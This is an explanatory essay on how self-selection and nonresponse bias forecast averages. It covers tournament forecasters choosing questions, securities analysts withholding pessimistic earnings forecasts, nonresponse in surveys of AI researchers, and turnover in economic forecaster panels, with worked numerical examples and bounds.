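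The participants also differ from those in the Good Judgment Project. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's forecasters and report that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. They forecast for two years, while Widmer and colleagues' participants took part in a single session of about an hour. Experienced forecasters may well choose better than novices, but the 2021 experiments can't show it. The experiments could also have missed a small benefit of choice among novices, since the second experiment was designed to detect effects explaining about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

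Bennett worked on one of the teams in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran to find ways to combine human and machine forecasts. About 600 Mechanical Turk workers took part each week, and at first they could forecast any open question. After seven weeks, 54% of their forecasts were on the most popular quarter of the 111 questions, and many other questions still had only about five forecasters after a week.

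Extra forecasts on a popular question improve accuracy little. If people's errors are independent, the reducible part of their average's expected squared error is proportional to 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of people. Going from 5 people to 10 therefore removes 15 times as much error as going from 75 to 150. In a simulation on the 18 questions that had resolved by then, Bennett capped each question at 75 forecasts, discarding half of the total. The crowd's Brier score worsened only from 0.378 to 0.381, on a scale from 0 to 2.

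From the eighth week, the team let people choose new questions only from the ten with the fewest forecasters. The table compares the team's crowd with a control group that the organisers ran without this restriction.

| Brier score, 0 to 2 | Questions | Bennett's team | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 94 | 0.389 | 0.349 |
| Choice of the ten least popular | 295 | 0.319 | 0.345 |

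The team went from 0.040 worse than the control group to 0.026 better. That change would be just significant on a conventional test (p ≈ 0.04), but Bennett's Bayes factor was 0.99, so the data fit an effect and no effect almost equally well. At most, we can say that restricting choice didn't visibly harm the crowd and may have helped it by spreading people out.

### The dispute over teams and training

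The Good Judgment Project gave some forecasters a short course in probability and put some in teams. Its 2014 paper concluded that both made people better forecasters. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the data with an item response model. Their best-fitting models for the first two years included one or more extra variables, and adding these made the effects of teams and training on estimated ability shrink, vanish or, in some cases, reverse.

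The extra variables measure what Hauenstein and colleagues call strategic responding. Mellers, one of the researchers behind the original study, describes it as two traits, one for which questions a person selects and one for when they forecast. Picking easier questions and forecasting late could both make someone look more skilled than they are. Hauenstein and colleagues also found that superforecasters differ from other forecasters in such traits, so it is hard to tell why superforecasters do better. Consistent scores from year to year don't show that skill is the reason, because a habit of forecasting late would produce them too.

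If training only led people to choose easier questions, their average scores would improve without their forecasts getting any better. The 2014 paper had some protection against this because, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein, it used standardised Brier scores, which compare each person with the others who answered the same question. That removes most of the reward for picking easy questions. Late forecasting is a harder problem. Suppose a skilled forecaster expects an average score of 0.20 on a question in the first half of the time it is open and 0.06 in the second. Someone who forecasts throughout averages 0.13, while an equally skilled person who joins halfway averages 0.06. The latecomer looks much better on the same question unless the organiser fills in scores for the missing days.

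In her reply in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers rejects the idea that these traits are separate from ability. She argues that choosing questions and timing forecasts are "not bugs but features", skills that accurate forecasters must have. Her argument is strong when forecasters pick questions they know about or revise a forecast when news arrives, since both improve the forecasts that other people use. It is weaker when they pick questions that are easy for everyone or wait until the answer is nearly obvious, because users could have got the same benefit from anyone else.

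Adjusting for question choice can also mislead, because training can change which questions people choose. Suppose that in an untrained group of 20, only the ten strong forecasters attempt hard questions, with an average squared error of 0.010 beyond the floor. In a similar group that receives training, the ten strong forecasters improve to 0.008, and the ten weak ones gain enough confidence to try the hard questions too. Their error is 0.030, down from the 0.040 they would have had without training. The trained group's average error on hard questions is then 0.019, nearly twice the untrained group's, even though training helped everyone. A reversed effect therefore doesn't prove that training made people worse. An item response model reduces this problem by estimating each person's ability separately, but it has little data on weak forecasters who avoid the hard questions.

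Training seems to affect participation as well as accuracy. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a later test from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to either about 30 minutes of training or popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. The trained group did better by 0.56 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Trained participants who saw an animated version were more accurate than those who saw a static one, and they attempted about 5% more questions. These results support the original conclusion, but because training can change which questions people attempt, they don't show how much of the gain would remain if everyone had answered the same ones.

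*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) returns to the original tournament and compares 214 newcomers who received the probability training with 199 who didn't. The trained group's written explanations used more of the techniques taught in the course, but their forecasts were not significantly more accurate. If the two studies had measured accuracy the same way, an effect as large as 0.56 would almost certainly have shown up in groups of this size. The benefit of training may therefore be smaller than the later test suggests, or depend on the people and the course.

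Mellers has proposed an experiment with Hauenstein and colleagues in which everyone forecasts every question within the same period, while the researchers vary training and teams. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists the proposal as funded. The design would show whether training helps when forecasters can't choose their questions. To test whether training also teaches people to choose questions better, the experiment would need a second group who receive the same training and then pick their own.

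### Keeping the choice and the comparison

A platform can let forecasters choose questions and still measure their skill if it also assigns each of them some questions at random. The random questions give a record that doesn't depend on choice, and the chosen ones add people's special knowledge to the crowd forecast. If a forecaster beats the crowd's Brier score by 0.01 on random questions and by 0.03 on chosen ones, the difference of 0.02 is an estimate of how much their choosing adds. Picking easy questions wouldn't produce this difference, because the lowest expected score a question allows is the same for the forecaster and the crowd, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

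Widmer and colleagues propose something similar for large tournaments. Organisers would begin by giving each forecaster a broad range of questions, with some choice, to see where they do well and whether their preferences match their results. Those who judge their own ability well would then get more freedom to choose. The rest would mostly receive questions on subjects where they had already done well, and occasionally one on another subject in case the organisers had misjudged their strengths.

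## Securities analysts who stay silent about bad news

Nobody assigns companies to securities analysts at random, as a tournament organiser can do with questions. Analysts work mostly for brokerage firms and publish research on listed companies for investors. They forecast each company's earnings per share, which is its profit for a quarter or a year divided by the number of shares, and they usually add a recommendation on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". An analyst who expects poor results can publish a low forecast or withhold it.

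Earnings forecasts are amounts of money, so the Brier score doesn't apply to them. Researchers usually measure the error by subtracting the actual earnings from the forecast and dividing by the share price. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic, and analysts' errors are positive on average.

### How silence gets into the consensus

Data companies collect analysts' earnings forecasts for each company and publish an average, called the consensus. Investors treat it as the market's expectation, so a company that earns more is said to have "beaten" it. *Security Analyst Independence* (2004), a book from the research foundation of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes the main databases. I/B/E/S gives a monthly mean, median and standard deviation, along with the number of forecasts. First Call, a competitor, recalculated its figures whenever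 a broker started or stopped covering a company. Neither average includes analysts who haven't published a forecast. Both databases let the majority of contributing analysts decide whether to leave certain one-off gains and losses out of earnings, so the definition of earnings also depends on who takes part.

An analyst who stops publishing can also leave an outdated forecast in the consensus. Suppose ten analysts forecast earnings of $2.00 a share, and bad news then lowers everyone's private estimate to $1.80. Six publish the new figure and four do nothing. The consensus is $1.88 if the database still counts the four old forecasts and $1.80 if it removes them. The second figure is right, but only because the ten analysts agree. When analysts disagree and the most pessimistic ones stop publishing, the consensus is too high even if the database removes their old forecasts.

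### Why an analyst might prefer to say nothing

Maureen McNichols, an accounting professor who studied analysts' choices with Patricia O'Brien, gives three reasons analysts stay silent about bad news in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Analysts build a reputation by finding winners. Good news brings in more trading commissions, because any investor can buy a share but sellers are mainly people who already own it. Analysts also want to stay on good terms with a company's managers, who supply information and may hire the brokerage's investment bankers.

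The working paper *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News* (Scherbina 2002) gives examples of the last two pressures. In 1998 *Business Week* reported that a brokerage earned about five cents a share on institutional investors' trades, and could earn 15 to 20 times as much per share by handling a company's first public sale of stock. Several analysts told *The New York Times* that AOL stopped returning calls from two Merrill Lynch analysts after they downgraded the company in 2001.

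These pressures alone might lead analysts to publish inflated forecasts. But their pay also depends on a reputation for accuracy, and anyone can check a published forecast once the results come out. Staying silent lets them avoid both angry phone calls and visible mistakes.

Analysts can also be silent about a weak company because they never studied it. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) starts from the premise that analysts with limited time strongly prefer to spend it on companies they expect to do well. Analysts who skip a weak company have no forecast to withhold, but the consensus still loses people who would probably have been pessimistic.

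### Companies that analysts add and drop

McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms who covered 3,774 companies. Analysts gave "strong buy" recommendations more often to companies they had just added than to those they continued to cover, and gave lower recommendations to companies they were about to drop.

Recommendations alone could reflect salesmanship, so McNichols and O'Brien also looked at each company's later return on equity, which is its profit relative to the money shareholders have in the business. It was highest for companies the analysts had added, followed by those they kept covering, those they dropped, and those none of them covered, so the analysts' favourable views were partly right. According to Scherbina's summary, the earnings forecasts for newly added companies were also less inflated than the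 last forecasts for companies about to be dropped. If analysts had simply been promoting their new picks, we would expect the forecasts for those companies to be more inflated.

Analysts who kept covering a company were also slower to report bad news than good news. The median gap was 98 days between upgrades of a stock and 127 days between downgrades. Some analysts may have been waiting for better news, or for another analyst to downgrade the stock first.

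The dropped companies are the best evidence of withholding, because the analyst had been following them and probably had a view. The uncovered companies are better evidence of where analysts spend their time. The start of coverage is also hard to date. Researchers usually use an analyst's first recommendation in a database, but *Identification of Analyst Coverage Initiations* notes that this date can be wrong if the database is incomplete, and that the method misses analysts who return to a company they had dropped.

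### How far silence raises the average

Suppose analysts' private estimates for a company follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, and everyone more than one standard deviation below the mean stays silent. That silences about 16% of them. The mean of the remaining estimates is too high by

φ(1) ÷ Φ(1) = 0.242 ÷ 0.841 = 0.29 standard deviations,

where φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation from its centre and Φ(1) is the share of the curve above the cutoff. Publishing the median instead helps a little, as it is too high by 0.20. Adding more analysts doesn't help at all, because the same share of them stays silent.

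The error grows quickly as analysts disagree more. In the table, the average private estimate is always $2.00 and nobody publishes a forecast below $1.90.

| Standard deviation of private estimates | Share who stay silent | Published mean | Error in the mean | Standard deviation of published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 2% | $2.003 | 0.3 cents | 4.7 cents |
| 10 cents | 16% | $2.029 | 2.9 cents | 7.9 cents |
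| 20 cents | 31% | $2.102 | 10.2 cents | 13.9 cents |
| 40 cents | 40% | $2.258 | 25.8 cents | 26.0 cents |

Doubling the disagreement from 10 to 20 cents makes the error about 3.5 times as large, because more forecasts fall below the cutoff and those above it are further from the true mean. This assumes the cutoff stays at $1.90. If analysts tolerated lower forecasts when opinions differed more, so that the cutoff stayed one standard deviation below the mean, the error would only double.

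Investors can't see analysts' private estimates, but they can see how much the published forecasts vary (the last column). This spread understates the real disagreement, but it still grows with the error. So if pessimists are staying silent, the consensus should be most inflated for companies whose published forecasts vary widely.

### Scherbina's test

Scherbina builds this prediction into a model in which each analyst combines public information with a private tip and stays silent if the combined estimate falls too far below the public one. After each round of forecasts, everyone learns the others' tips and the error shrinks. It falls by nearly half each round when there are ten analysts whose private tips have twice the standard error of the public information. The model therefore predicts that when analysts disagree more about a company, its consensus forecast starts the year more inflated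 and falls faster.

To test this, Scherbina took data from 1983 to 2000 and sorted companies into five groups by the spread of analysts' published earnings forecasts three months into the financial year. She then measured how quickly the gap between the consensus and the eventual earnings closed. The gap closed by 0.10% of the share price a month in the group with the least disagreement and by 0.28% in the group with the most, or 5 cents and 14 cents a month on a $50 share. The pattern held among small and large companies, but it was about three times as strong among the smallest fifth as among the largest.

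Share prices seemed to follow the inflated consensus. Shares in the low-disagreement group returned 0.63 percentage points a month more than those in the high-disagreement group. Around earnings announcements, disagreement predicted poor returns only to the extent that it predicted an inflated consensus. The return gap was smaller for companies whose shares traded more when analysts disagreed, as we would expect if pessimistic investors could sell and bring the price down.

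But the lowest published forecast also fell over the year, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. If only the most pessimistic analysts were silent, the lowest forecast should rise as the spread narrows. Scherbina points out that, taken literally, this would mean even analysts with average views were keeping quiet, and suggests analysts may also inflate their early forecasts on purpose.

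*Earnings Surprises, Mispricing and the Dispersion Anomaly* explains the return gap without assuming that pessimistic analysts stay silent. It finds that the gap is concentrated around earnings announcements, and traces it to forecasts that are expected to be too low and to companies' efforts to guide analysts towards numbers the companies can beat. On this account, investors misjudge which companies are guiding analysts this way.

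Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, measured silence more directly, by the share of analysts who had stopped revising their annual forecasts for a company. A higher share predicted disappointing earnings and falling stock prices around the announcement. This is better evidence of silence than the spread of forecasts, which could be wide for many reasons.

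### Pessimists who publish late

Some pessimistic analysts delay their forecasts instead of abandoning them. Barron, Byard and Liang (2013), in *Analyst Pessimism and Forecast Timing*, found that analysts who published their first forecast for a company in the last six months before its annual results were more pessimistic than those who had started earlier and were still revising during that period. According to Joshi's (2013) digest summary of the paper, the sample covered 14,240 analysts and 9,512 companies between 1989 and 2010, with 48,955 combinations of company and year.

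Analysts who start forecasting late can lower the consensus even if no one revises a forecast. If eight analysts forecast $2.05 all year and four more join in the autumn at $1.90, the mean falls to $2.00. Barron and colleagues conclude that late starters explain a substantial part of the well-known fall in analysts' optimism as the results approach.

The effect was stronger for companies whose shares were cheap and safe to sell short, meaning to borrow and sell in the hope of buying them back for less. That fits a commission motive, since a gloomy forecast can generate trades when investors can bet against the share. Late starters might instead be less attached to an old number, since an analyst who said $2.05 in the spring may be slow to abandon it. But that attachment wouldn't obviously depend on the cost of short selling.

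The effect was also stronger after 2000, when a US rule stopped companies from giving information to favoured analysts first. This is harder to interpret, because more pessimists may have been delaying, or pessimists who would once have stayed silent all year may have started to publish late.

### Recent evidence, much of it from China

Chinese analysts almost never publish a negative recommendation. In *The Truth of Silence*, Shi and Yang (2024) counted 866,871 reports from 2010 to 2023, of which only 0.13% recommended "sell" or "strong sell". They measured silence about a company as the average number of days since each brokerage's last report on it, counting only brokerages that had published one in the past year. Each month they ranked companies by silence. Stocks in the tenth with the longest silence lost 0.28% on average over the following month, while those in the tenth with the shortest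 gained 0.71%.

Companies with more analyst silence later had more bad news and less good news. The next earnings surprise was more than half a standard deviation lower for the tenth of companies with the most silence than for the tenth with the least.

Analysts might just have lost interest in these companies. To check, Shi and Yang used a Chinese rule requiring companies to disclose analysts' site visits. Analysts who visited during the silence were presumably still paying attention. The return gap was 1.08 percentage points a month for companies with visits and 0.95 for those without, so inattention can't explain the whole pattern. But the gap was nearly as large at companies nobody visited, and there the test can't show whether analysts had lost interest or were keeping quiet about bad news.

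Wu, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Analysts' Disagreement, Self-Selection, and Stock Returns*, also using Chinese data, split the consensus error into deliberate inflation and silence. The part due to silence is

share silent × (average published forecast − average forecast of the silent analysts).

In the one-standard-deviation example, the silent analysts average 1.53 below the true mean, which gives 0.159 × (0.29 + 1.53) = 0.29, the same answer as before. Wu and colleagues estimate the silent share from the drop in the number of reports from one quarter to the next, and find that companies with more silence had lower returns around their earnings announcements. This measure is rough because the number of reports can also fall when an analyst changes jobs. Under their model, both silence and deliberate inflation should grow as a company's earnings become harder to predict, so Scherbina's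 first test can't distinguish between them.

Shortly before a company reports results, analysts in the United States tend to leave out good news rather than bad news. WashU's *Stock analysts accentuate the negative so firms can achieve more positives* (2019), a university summary of research on 8,860 analysts, reports that they were more likely to revise current-quarter forecasts down (19.5%) than up (13%), but more likely to revise target prices and forecasts of future earnings up (11.2%) than down (9.3%). Companies whose target prices analysts had raised were the most likely to meet or beat their forecasts, which suggests that the analysts knew some good news and kept it out of those forecasts. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, conclude that this help from analysts partly replaces the accounting adjustments a company might otherwise use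 to meet the forecast. So an evaluator can't assume that the missing information is always bad news, because that depends on how soon the company reports results.

### Other explanations for analysts' optimism

Published forecasts could also be too high because analysts inflate them for gain or make honest mistakes. Analysts have mostly the same motives for inflating a forecast as for withholding one, so the two are hard to separate.

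Career incentives can give analysts a reason to stay silent about bad news. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Very accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Analysts could respond by raising their forecasts or by withholding the low ones. An analyst with five forecasts above the consensus and five below can withhold three of the low ones and be above it 71% of the time, without publishing anything they don't believe.

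Investment banking gives a cleaner comparison, because some of the analysts covering a company work for a bank that has sold the company's shares and others don't. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found that the affiliated analysts gave more positive recommendations but lower earnings forecasts. Small investors tended to act on the recommendations, and large investors on the forecasts. An optimistic analyst should be positive in both, so the mismatch looks like deliberate distortion aimed at less sophisticated investors. Among unaffiliated analysts, those with more positive recommendations did have higher forecasts, which fits real optimism.

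Selection alone can make published estimates too optimistic. If ten analysts each make an unbiased estimate and only the two most enthusiastic decide to cover the company, the average of their estimates will be about 1.27 standard deviations too high. Neither of them has lied, and the other eight may not have considered the consequences of speaking up.

The main evidence that analysts make honest mistakes is that they react too little to recent news. Researchers have found this even at Value Line, a research service that sells no securities and does no banking. *Mood and Analyst Optimism and Accuracy* reports that forecasts are more optimistic near holidays and more pessimistic after deadly disasters, which a desire for commissions would not easily explain.

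*Security Analyst Independence* tested the explanations together on data from 1980 to 1996. Unlike most studies, it included the companies that analysts ignored, 349,172 cases in all. It estimated what made a forecast more likely to be optimistic than pessimistic, and what made a company more likely to have no forecast than a pessimistic one.

| | More optimistic forecasts | More companies with no forecast |
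|---|---|---|
| Poor profits the following year (selection) | Yes, in 15 of 17 years | Yes, in 12 of 17 years |
| Poor past share returns (slow reaction to news) | Yes, in all 17 years | Yes, in 15 of 17 years |
| Heavy trading in the shares (commissions) | Yes, in 14 of 17 years | No, fewer in all 17 years |
| Recent banking business with the analyst's firm | No reliable effect | No, fewer in all 17 years |

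They conclude that selection, slow reaction and commissions each contribute separately. But the first column is weak evidence for selection. When a company's profits slump unexpectedly, earlier forecasts look optimistic in hindsight, and the slump often lasts into the following year, so the same link would appear even if no analyst had stayed silent. The second column is more relevant but may understate the effect, because the researchers controlled separately for whether a company made a loss, and loss-making companies had about eight times the odds of having no forecast rather than a pessimistic one. Selection may also have weakened over the period, as the share of public companies with at least one analyst rose from 26% to 66%.

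If analysts' silence explains some of the optimism in published forecasts, an evaluator should be able to correct part of that bias. Hayes and Levine (2000), in *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*, assumed that the published forecasts formed a bell curve with the lower end cut off, and estimated the centre of the full curve. Their estimates were more accurate and less biased than the mean or median of the published forecasts. This supports the selection explanation, though lowering an optimistic consensus for almost any reason would reduce its bias.

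There is also direct support for the view that analysts inflate their forecasts deliberately. *Is analyst optimism intentional?*, a doctoral dissertation, finds that they inflate less when the market is better able to detect the inflation. Overall, the evidence that analysts withhold pessimistic forecasts is good, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the average optimism comes from this withholding.

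### Whose record benefits

Withholding low estimates can make an analyst's own published forecasts more accurate while making the consensus less accurate. Suppose the average private estimate equals the actual earnings, analysts' errors are independent, and analysts stay silent when their estimates are more than one standard deviation below the mean. The table shows the expected squared error, scaled so that a single analyst who always publishes has an error of 1.

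| | Everyone publishes | Pessimists stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst's published forecasts | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Consensus of 10 analysts | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Consensus of 40 analysts | 0.025 | 0.10 |

The individual analyst looks 29% more accurate because silence removes some of their worst errors. The consensus becomes less accurate because it loses forecasts that are too low, which would have offset those that are too high. This effect is greatest for widely followed companies, where the consensus would otherwise be very accurate.

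Staying silent helps an analyst's accuracy record if the pessimistic forecast would have been wrong. The companies that analysts dropped in McNichols and O'Brien's study did worse, so some of the silent analysts were right and gave up the credit for an accurate forecast. They protected their relationship with the company, and perhaps their career. Dropping companies can still lower an analyst's average error if those companies are hard to forecast, as loss-making ones tend to be. An evaluator can remove that advantage by comparing each analyst only with others covering the same company.

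Waiting to publish also makes an individual analyst look more accurate, as it does for forecasters in tournaments. It makes the consensus less accurate in the early months, when investors have the least other information. Unlike waiting, going quiet while an old forecast stands hurts both the analyst's record and the consensus if the results are poor, because the old forecast still counts.

Value Line removes much of its analysts' choice about which companies to forecast and when. It picks about 1,700 companies that it thinks will interest its subscribers, and its analysts update each one every 13 weeks on a fixed schedule, so they can't wait for better news or quietly drop a company that is doing badly. However, some forecasts are up to 13 weeks old when the results come out.

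## Expert surveys: who answers and who stays on the panel

The organisers of an expert survey choose the questions and the deadline, much as Value Line does for its analysts, but they can't make anyone answer. They usually publish the average or median answer without scoring it, because many questions are about events decades away. That figure is misleading if the people who answered think differently from those who didn't.

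Expert surveys lose answers in three ways. Some invited experts never reply, which survey researchers call unit nonresponse. Others reply but leave a question blank or choose "no opinion", which is item nonresponse. In panels surveyed every few months, members also join, leave and skip rounds.

### Researchers who never reply

Surveys of AI researchers usually get answers from about 15% to 20% of the people they invite. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed authors at two leading machine learning conferences and had a response rate of 21%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of authors at the same conferences, in which 524 of 2,652 people (20%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), from the research group AI Impacts, had a response rate of 15%, which is about normal for a survey of its size. The median rate across 199 surveys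 of all kinds was 26%, but the expected rate is about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, as the AI Impacts survey was.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if replying has nothing to do with a person's views. But suppose 15% of researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and everyone else puts it at 2%, so the true average is 6.2%. If the worried researchers are twice as likely to reply, they make up 26% of respondents, and the survey average is 9.3%. The median is more reliable here because it is 2% either way, but it doesn't reflect the views of the worried minority.

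The survey organisers knew about the risk. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* kept its questionnaire to 12 minutes, promised confidentiality and left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views would have no special reason to open the questionnaire. It also compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country.

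The 2019 survey shows that the result of a response-bias check can depend on which characteristics it compares. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports no worrying response bias, and notes that 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which used the same survey to study where AI researchers want to live, also reports no worrying bias overall. But its regression, which included 446 non-respondents, found that respondents were more likely to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure based on publications and citations. If university and company researchers disagree about AI, the published average leans towards the views of university researchers.

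None of these comparisons measures opinions. In the example above, the survey would overstate the average by half even if the worried researchers were just as senior and widely cited as the rest. The AI Impacts team looked for signs of response bias in the survey as a whole and in some individual questions, and found nothing that would change the results much. That is reassuring about the differences they could check, but it can't rule out a difference in views between the people who responded and those who didn't.

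The most direct way to check for non-response bias is to ask the people who didn't reply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey from the early 2010s, describes one such check. The organisers suspected that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely, or a confused idea, were not responding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." So they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the theory of AI and 17 from a list of the field's most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond.

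The three who answered all expected human-level AI sooner than their group's average, and two of them also expected it sooner than the median. This is slight evidence against the suspicion, but the other 25 did not answer even under pressure, and a sceptic as firm as Dreyfus would have been among them.

Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, the result could still depend on who was invited. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares its result with a separate survey in which other groups answered an almost identical question. The median year given for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do people's jobs as well as they can, was 2057 among machine learning researchers, 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

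### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski is known for working out what data with missing answers can show before anyone makes assumptions about the gaps. For a survey average, this means filling in every missing answer with the lowest possible value, then with the highest. If a share r of the people invited respond and their average answer is m, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then

r × m ≤ average for everyone invited ≤ r × m + (1 − r) × 100%.

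If 15% of the invited experts respond and their average answer is 10%, the average for everyone invited could be anywhere from 1.5% (0.15 × 10%), if all the nonrespondents would have answered 0%, to 86.5% (1.5% + 85%), if they would all have answered 100%.

The gap between the bounds equals the share who didn't respond, here 85 points. As in Meng's election example, a bigger sample doesn't fix this. With 3,000 respondents whose answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the ordinary margin of error would be only about half a point either way, but the bounds would be just as wide. The bounds are even less helpful for the whole group's median, which could be anything unless more than half the people invited respond.

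A range from 1.5% to 86.5% is too wide to be useful on its own, and nobody thinks that every silent researcher is certain of a catastrophe. Adding assumptions one at a time narrows the range and lets readers see how much each one contributes.

| Assumption about the 85% who didn't respond | Average for everyone invited |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% to 86.5% |
| Their average is somewhere from 0% to 30% | 1.5% to 27% |
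| Their average is within 5 points of the respondents' | 5.75% to 14.25% |
| Their average is the same as the respondents' | 10% |

Most published averages correspond to the last row, though few publications state this. For the overall average to be below 5%, the non-respondents would have to average less than 4.1%, well under half the respondents' average. A reader who finds that implausible can reject an overall average below 5% without settling on an exact figure.

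Some conclusions hold without any assumptions about what nonrespondents believe. If 15% of those invited respond, and 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, then at least 6% of everyone invited holds that view. In a survey sent to 20,000 people, that is at least 1,200 researchers, enough to refute a claim that hardly anyone in the field is worried.

### Reweighting the answers

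The usual alternative is to reweight the answers so that the respondents resemble the people invited. Suppose 60% of the people invited work in universities, but 75% of the respondents do. If the university researchers' answers average 8% and the others' average 16%, the raw average is 10%. Weighting each group by its share of the people invited gives 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 16% = 11.2%.

Reweighting gives a single, usable number and corrects a skew that *Skilled and Mobile* documents. But it assumes that within each group, people who replied think the same as people who didn't (the answers are "missing at random", as defined in the first section). The survey's own data can't test this. If the worried researchers who were twice as likely to reply were spread evenly between universities and companies, reweighting would not correct their overrepresentation.

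A reweighted average is a reasonable best guess when the organisers know which groups replied too rarely. The bounds, with an assumption or two, show how wrong that guess could be. Reporting only the guess gives readers too much confidence in it. The widest bounds are also a poor summary on their own, because they allow for the possibility that every researcher who ignored the email holds an extreme view, which is unlikely.

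Better data would help more than either method. Suppose the organisers chose 100 non-respondents at random and persuaded 60 of them to answer, perhaps by paying them. Only 40% of the original 85% would then be unaccounted for, so the gap between the bounds would shrink from 85 points to 34, ignoring the sampling error from using a small group.

### Questions left blank

Respondents often skip questions, so each average in a survey may come from a different group. In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, 524 people responded, but the analysis of forecasts used only 296 responses after exclusions. That is 11% of the people contacted, so worst-case bounds on a forecast would be 89 points apart, rather than 80 with all 524 responses.

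Survey organisers sometimes encourage respondents to skip questions. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities in AI reliability and security, asked specialists to answer only in areas that matched their expertise. It received 53 responses, and some areas consistently got fewer than others, even though the invitations were roughly balanced. Because the survey was anonymous, the organisers couldn't tell whether people had favoured their own fields.

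Favouring one's own field matters more in a survey of priorities than in a forecasting tournament. If everyone rates only their own area, and rates it a point too high, every area gains a point and the ranking stays the same. If outsiders also rate one area, without adding the extra point, that area drops down the list for a reason unrelated to its merit. Asking a random subset of respondents to rate areas outside their own would show how much insiders' and outsiders' ratings differ.

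Surveys without a "no opinion" option can also collect numbers that aren't really forecasts, because some respondents who feel unable to judge the odds say 50%. Suppose 14 of 20 experts give probabilities averaging 10% and the other six have no opinion. The published average is 10% if those six can choose "no opinion", but 22% if they all write 50% instead. Organisers can avoid much of this by keeping the option and publishing how many people chose it, which is useful information in itself.

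### When the panel changes

Some surveys question a standing panel every quarter, and economists treat a rise in the average answer as a rise in expectations. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the European Central Bank (ECB) run the two best-known panels of professional economic forecasters. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) report in *Surveys of Professionals* that the American survey has averaged about 40 respondents a round and the European one just under 60. They also report that members of both panels come and go and sometimes skip part or all of the questionnaire.

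But panel dropout can also raise the average, as in the first section's example. If five members forecast inflation of 2% and five forecast 3%, and three of those who said 2% skip the next round, the average rises from 2.5% to 2.71%. A central banker could reasonably read this as a warning about inflation. The standard deviation of the forecasts also falls, from 0.50 to 0.45 percentage points, so the panel seems to agree more.

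Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, document this problem in the American survey. They point out that changes in the panel would be harmless if organisers recruited at random from a stable population and if members' decisions to answer had nothing to do with their beliefs about inflation, but that there is no evidence for either assumption. They recommend following individual forecasters instead of panel averages. For example, plotting each person's forecasts before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows that nearly everyone who answered in both quarters lowered their growth forecasts, which an average from a changing panel can't show.

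For users who still want an average, they recommend calculating it from a fixed group. In the inflation example, the seven people who answered both times averaged 2.71% in each quarter, so the estimated change is correctly zero. But a fixed group excludes anyone who missed either round.

Clements (2021), in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, describes a way to include them, which Engelberg and colleagues also proposed. The analyst takes everyone who answered at least once and assumes that the missing people's forecasts changed by no more than the most extreme changes among those who answered twice. Suppose the seven regulars changed their forecasts by between −0.1 and +0.3 points, for an average of +0.1. The published average would rise by 0.31 points, from 2.5% to 2.81%. The change for all ten people must be between

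(7 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.04 and (7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.16 points.

These bounds are narrow enough to exclude the published rise. But the assumption behind them could fail, because the missing members' views might have changed the most. Clements also notes that the method treats a first-time member like a regular who missed a round.

Forecasters are also hard to match across rounds because an identification number may not always refer to the same person. Clements and colleagues explain that in the American survey, a forecaster who changes jobs may keep their number or leave it with the old employer, depending on whether the forecast seems to belong to the person or the firm. If a newcomer inherits the number, their forecasts could therefore look like a change of view by the previous forecaster.

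### How much turnover matters

Members who join or leave permanently probably have little effect on the average forecast from one round to the next. Clements studied 96 rounds of the American survey from 1991 to 2014, which averaged 39.3 respondents, 1.4 newcomers and 1.4 leavers per round. Even if every newcomer forecast inflation one percentage point higher than the person they replaced, the average would rise by only about 0.04 points a round. But newcomers tend to arrive in waves, as they did in 1995, 1999 and 2005, and a wave could move the average much more.

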